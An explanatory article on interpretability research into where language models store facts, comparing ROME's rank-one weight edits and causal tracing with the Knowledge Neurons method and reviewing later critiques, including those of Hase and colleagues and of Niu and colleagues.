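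Every method could make the model repeat the new statement. Fine-tuning also worked on paraphrases, but it changed the model's answers for many of the neighbors, and for almost all of them on GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning left the answers for most neighbors unchanged but failed on about half of the paraphrases. Of the four methods, only ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbors.

These scores measure how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, not by how much. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer led by an average of 94 percentage points on the edited prompt. On paraphrases it led by only 33 points, compared with 47 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the final version of the paper, the margins on paraphrases are wider for two smaller GPT-2 models, at 57 and 60 points.

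Freely generated text gives a better idea of what an edit does. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-J answered a question about getting there from Berlin by recommending a train to Rome. When the team changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with a physician friend and, in another passage, as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as a scientist who studied the heavens. The model fabricated the vaccine claim, and Meng and colleagues warned that an edited model will generate plausible new details with no factual basis.

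After some edits, the model described the subject as a different kind of thing. When the model was edited to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it wrote that the company had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The team also asked people to compare ROME's text with text from constrained fine-tuning, and they rated ROME's as somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had missed.

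The first version of the paper framed all this as a difference between "knowing" and "saying", and its abstract proposed separate sets of neurons for knowing an abstract fact and for uttering a particular word. To test this, the team edited 350 facts either with ROME at the early site or by fine-tuning attention weights at the late one. The attention edits often taught the model to recite the new statement, but they almost never carried over to paraphrases. This fits the proposal, but the team used a different editing method at each site, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. The published title replaced "factual knowledge" with "factual associations", a more modest description of what the experiments measure.

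In the final version, the team ran ROME itself at a range of layers and tokens. The edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, the same region the team had identified by tracing. They took this match as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

Two conferences rejected the paper before NeurIPS accepted it in 2022. Bau recalled in his lecture that reviewers doubted anyone could locate a fact in a neural network. His team responded by gathering three kinds of evidence: causal tracing, the experiment that disabled the MLP layers, and the success of the edits, which he called the third leg of the tripod.

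Hase and colleagues challenged the third argument, that tracing and editing agree. They do agree on average over many facts, but tracing places many individual facts well away from the layers ROME normally edits. If editing works because it reaches the place where a fact is stored, then an edit at a particular layer should succeed most often for the facts that tracing finds at that layer.

They tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, five at a time, and then used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, from the first to the last of the model's 28. Their measure of success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

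$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and that adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

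ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and a good part of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at layer 28. But the high scores also weaken the storage claim. If ROME can write a new answer almost as easily at layer 1 or layer 25 as at layer 6, its success at layer 6 is little evidence of where the old answer was. Hase and colleagues also report the same lack of a relationship between tracing and edit success with other measures of success, other editing methods and other models, so the near-perfect scores here can't fully explain it.

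They then changed the task to see whether tracing results would predict editing success. In the variant closest to causal tracing, which they call Fact Forcing, the subject stays noisy and the edit has to restore the true answer. Tracing results were somewhat related to success on this task. Even so, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than choosing the layer from each fact's tracing result.

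The conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact equally well slightly reduces the conflict, since it predicts that the choice of layer within that range shouldn't matter, but it doesn't explain why edits also succeed far outside the range. Hase and colleagues undermine the argument that a successful edit to a layer shows the fact was stored there. They still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study how a model processes facts, and the experiment that disabled the MLP layers does not depend on editing.

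Kowshik and Feucht describe other evidence for the role of MLP layers that also doesn't rely on editing. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues switched off parts of a model across ten layers and checked how much information about a subject remained at its token. Switching off the MLP outputs reduced the share of related words they could read there by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. This supports a large role for MLP layers in recalling facts, though ten layers is again a broad region.

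The editing method has proved useful whatever the answer. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended it to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. Meng's MIT thesis, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models* (2024), gives the upper figure as 10,000.

By February 2026 Bau described the idea that MLP layers store facts as a hypothesis that most people believe, but that is "not totally proven", with evidence still accumulating. As evidence from editing, he said that ROME works better than fine-tuning the model or training a second network to change its weights. This compares editing methods, whereas Hase and colleagues had compared layers using the same method, so it doesn't answer their objection.

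Bau also acknowledged limits to the view of a matrix as a memory. A matrix can return the instrument Miles Davis plays when given the key for Miles Davis, but Bau knew of no practical way to make it list the musicians it stores. He considered it an open question whether an edit's effects on other stored facts are random or follow the meaning of the edited fact. If they follow its meaning, moving the Space Needle to Rome might, for example, also move a Seattle stadium to Florence.

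## Knowledge Neurons: the rival account that places a fact in single neurons

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as one memory that all the layer's neurons share, so one edit can involve thousands of them. Knowledge Neurons, which Meng and colleagues compared with ROME, looks for a handful of neurons that express a fact and changes only those. Both methods build on the same earlier idea about what MLP layers do.

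### One memory entry per neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in an MLP layer acts as one entry in a memory. Their formula for the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector for a token, $k_i$ holds the weights into neuron $i$, and $v_i$ holds the weights out of it. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the token's vector matches the incoming weights, and the nonlinear function $f$ turns this product into the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each $v_i$ by its neuron's activation and adds up the results.

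"Key" and "value" mean something different here than in ROME. For Geva and colleagues, a key is the set of weights leading into one neuron. In ROME, a key is the list of activations of all the neurons in the layer, and only the second matrix is the memory. Meng and colleagues say that their hypothesis differs from this "per-neuron view".

To find out what the entries contain, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. A graduate student looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared, and found at least one for every neuron. The texts for neurons in the lower layers often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes", while those for neurons in the upper layers more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

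The neurons had 3.6 recognizable patterns each on average, however, and they seldom determined the layer's output alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. Geva and colleagues compared the word each neuron's outgoing vector favored most with the word the layer's total output favored most. In at least 68% of cases, the layer favored a word that none of its neurons favored individually. Most of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the" and "of".

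### Finding the neurons for one fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the per-neuron view to facts. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. A typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___".

The method first scores each neuron's contribution to the right answer, using a technique called integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017:

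$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

In this formula, $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P$ is the probability of "Dublin" at a given activation of that neuron. The method raises the activation from zero to its normal value, measures at each point how much a tiny change would affect the probability, and adds up the results. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps and score neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer.

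For each prompt, Knowledge Neurons keeps the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score. Some of these may respond to the grammar or the wording, so the paper repeats the search with other phrasings of the same fact, nearly nine on average, and keeps the neurons that most phrasings share. The cut-off starts at 70% of the phrasings and is then adjusted for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The final average of 4.13 mostly reflects this adjustment, so it is not evidence that BERT needs only about four neurons to store a fact.

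The neurons were fairly specific. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers.

Dai and colleagues then changed the neurons' activations, much as Bau had done with units in image generators. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so zeroing the activations would reduce a probability of 50% to about 35%. For comparison, the team did the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active. Zeroing their activations lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

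The suppression test is less independent than it seems. Taken as written, the integral simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$$

This is the drop in probability when neuron $i$ alone is set to zero. So the method selects neurons for nearly the same effect that the suppression test measures. Doubling the activations is a better test, because it takes them outside the range the score covers.

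Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from Bing search results. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, for example, they took sentences that mentioned both places, blanked out "Dublin", and measured how strongly that fact's neurons activated. The average activation on sentences of this kind was 0.485, compared with 0.019 on sentences chosen only because they mentioned the first item (here, Ireland) and −0.018 on random text. Sentences that stated the relation activated the neurons most. "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" scored 5.77, while a sentence that praised Dublin as a destination scored 1.27.

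These examples suggest that the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the names. The averages are harder to interpret because the team blanked out the answer in the first group of sentences but a random word in the second. Neurons that activate whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin" would also produce a difference between the two averages.

### Rewriting and erasing facts in BERT

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edit the weights leading out of its neurons. They first discard any neuron that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation share. They then use word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words in the model. From each remaining neuron's outgoing vector, they subtract the embedding $t$ of the old answer and add eight times the embedding $t'$ of the new one:

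$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

The team tried this on ten facts for each of 34 relations. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same change to random neurons had these effects in 4.7% and 0% of cases, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. But about two-thirds of the edits failed, even in the model the team designed the method for.

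Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations that might reveal personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their outgoing vectors to zero. The table shows BERT's perplexity on the correct answers, which rises as the model assigns them lower probability.

| Erased relation | Erased relation: before | After | Other relations: before | After |
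|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 | 2,996.0 | 120.3 | 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 143.6 | 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 | 5,202.0 | 120.1 | 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | 138.0 | 151.9 |

The edits affected the chosen relation much more than the others, but "erasing" is a strong word for the result. The citizenship edit lowered the typical probability of the right country only from 1 in 28 (a perplexity of 28) to about 1 in 38. For birthplaces, BERT gave the right answer a typical probability of 1 in 1,450 before the edit, so there was little knowledge to remove. Dai and colleagues present both editing experiments as preliminary.

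### How the edit differs from ROME's

Written as a change to the whole matrix, the Knowledge Neurons edit has the same form as ROME's. Let $W$ be the second matrix of an MLP layer, with the vectors $v_i$ as its columns. The two edits are

$$W_{\text{KN}} = W + (8t' - t)\,s^T, \qquad W_{\text{ROME}} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The vector $s$ has a 1 for each selected neuron in the layer and a 0 for the rest. Both changes are rank-one, although Knowledge Neurons may edit several layers, each with its own $s$.

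The two methods' row vectors reflect different assumptions about where a fact is stored. ROME can give every neuron in the layer a different weight, positive or negative, and $C^{-1}$ reduces the effect on other keys. Knowledge Neurons gives a few neurons equal weight and the rest zero. Any prompt that activates the selected neurons will push the output toward the new answer, and the method protects other facts only by first excluding widely shared neurons. In Bau and colleagues' watermark test, a direction across all units had worked better than single units.

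The column vectors differ too. ROME searches for a value that makes the later layers produce the new answer. Knowledge Neurons assumes that adding the answer's word embedding will have this effect, which is simpler but ignores how the later layers will process the embedding.

Dai and colleagues look for neurons at the blank and find them mostly in the top layers, whereas ROME edits a middle layer at the last token of the subject. These results need not conflict. Meng and colleagues propose that in GPT, attention carries the fact to the last token of the prompt before the top layers process that token. If BERT works similarly, the neurons that Dai and colleagues found may help turn a retrieved fact into a word.

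Knowledge Neurons uses gradients to find its neurons, while Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose ROME's layer. In his February 2026 lecture, Bau explained that a gradient shows how a tiny change inside the network would affect the output, whereas causal tracing replaces an entire representation. He compared a gradient to giving someone a microdose of a weight-loss drug for one day and trying to measure the result. The effect might be too small to see, or might even be the opposite of what a full dose would do. Gradients are much faster to compute, and Bau said they can work well when the effect is very large, but the two methods often give different results.

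This contrast applies less fully to integrated gradients, which add up small changes from zero to a neuron's normal activation. Even so, Meng and colleagues found them less informative than causal tracing. They applied integrated gradients to whole layer vectors in GPT-2 XL, using some of the prompts they had traced. The maps were scattered and did not highlight the subject's last token or the middle MLP layers. They compared example maps for whole vectors, so the comparison does not directly test how well Dai and colleagues' scores identify single neurons.

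### The direct comparison on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues tested both editing methods on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact. The table gives the results from the final version of their paper. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so a method scores highly only if it does reasonably well on all three.

| Method | Overall score | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
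|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Knowledge Neurons barely changed the model's answers. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit. Accuracy on neighbors fell by about five percentage points. Fluency, measured by a score that drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 626.6 to 570.4, while ROME lowered it only to 621.9.

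The comparison put Knowledge Neurons at a disadvantage. Dai and colleagues had developed it for BERT, which has a quarter as many layers as GPT-2 XL and fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Meng and colleagues used a version by the research group EleutherAI with its default settings, but they searched for the best layer for fine-tuning and trained new versions of MEND on CounterFact-style edits. The data may also have suited Knowledge Neurons poorly, because its search relies on many phrasings of each fact, and a CounterFact record has one prompt for the edit and two paraphrases for testing.

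Poor adaptation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only 34.4% of the edits succeeded in BERT. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, also cite tests that Yunzhi Yao and colleagues ran on other models in 2023. On CounterFact, 47.86% of Knowledge Neurons edits succeeded in T5-XL but only 1.66% did in GPT-J. The method's success rate evidently depends heavily on the model, and it was below 50% in all these tests.

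ROME clearly edits GPT-2 XL better than Knowledge Neurons does, but that doesn't show that a direction is a better unit than a neuron, because the two methods also differ in the token and layers they target, how they select neurons, how many they change and what they write. A cleaner test would keep ROME's layer, token and procedure for finding the new value, but restrict the row vector to a few neurons.

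### Do the weights store knowledge?

Niu and colleagues criticize an assumption behind both methods, that MLP weights store knowledge. They began by running the Knowledge Neurons search on grammar. BLiMP, a collection of test sentences, has 1,000 pairs that differ only in a choice like "those horses" versus the ungrammatical "that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for the plural, which appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for the singular, which appeared for most nouns paired with "this" or "that".

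Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to use other plural words, such as "two", "both" and "several", which had played no part in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect word, reversing at most 5.2% of choices in the grammar tests that the team highlights.

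The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, which Niu and colleagues interpret as a sign that one mechanism handles both. Their result shows that the search is not specific to facts. It is weaker evidence about where BERT stores facts, because the search picks out any neuron that raises the probability of the right word at the blank, whether that word depends on geography or grammar.

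The team also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada and Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Across larger sets of facts, ROME changed the edited statement in over 96% of cases on both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but it scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms.

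Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged in their 2022 paper that ROME's associations run in one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits. A key-value memory should behave this way, since the key for Canada is not the key for Rome. The failure with reversed statements is a good reason not to call the stored association knowledge, but it isn't evidence against it being a memory. The failure with synonyms is harder to reconcile with ROME's account. If the middle layers recognize a subject and recall facts about it, "toothache" and "tooth pain" should produce similar keys.

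A related test measures whether a model can draw conclusions from an edited fact. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. According to Niu and colleagues, Yao's team found that editing methods succeeded about 50% of the time on such questions, compared with about 90% on paraphrases.

Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement. They could no longer distinguish the early site, where MLP layers matter most, from the late one, where attention does. Many individual facts also lacked a clear division between the two. They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that researchers need to study how these layers work with attention. Like Hase and colleagues, they found that tracing and editing are less closely related than ROME's account suggests,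 but they are more optimistic that understanding the whole mechanism better would lead to better edits.

### Neurons and directions since 2025

Researchers have continued to look for knowledge neurons, including in models that process images. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, studied MiniGPT-4, which combines an image encoder with the language model Llama 2. They removed an object, such as a bear, from a photograph and looked for MLP neurons whose activations changed. They then used gradients to keep only the neurons that contributed to the word "bear" in the model's caption.

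When the team added noise to these neurons, the model described the bear as "a large, dark-haired man" standing on the same rocky outcropping. Across 90 images, this method suppressed the target object more effectively than two earlier ways of finding neurons, though one of those did less damage to descriptions of other objects. The "knowledge" here is the ability to name something in a picture, which is closer to Bau's tree units than to a fact about Ireland. The location of a knowledge neuron also depends considerably on how researchers search for it. In the same model, Sato and Takagi's neurons were mostly in the middle and later layers, while one of the earlier methods tended to select neurons in the early layers and the other in the last layer.

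Other researchers prefer directions to neurons, and often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to Geva and colleagues' view of the MLP layer, and its title is its main conclusion. If a model's own neurons are almost as easy to interpret as directions chosen for that purpose, there is still a case for studying them. Bau's 2017 rotation experiment on AlexNet also supports studying neurons, because the original units matched far more concepts than random directions did. But neither result shows that a neuron is the best place to edit a fact.

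In his 2026 lecture, Bau treated the choice of unit as the experimenter's. Researchers who think the neurons work together as a vector can restrict causal tracing to some directions and leave the others unchanged.
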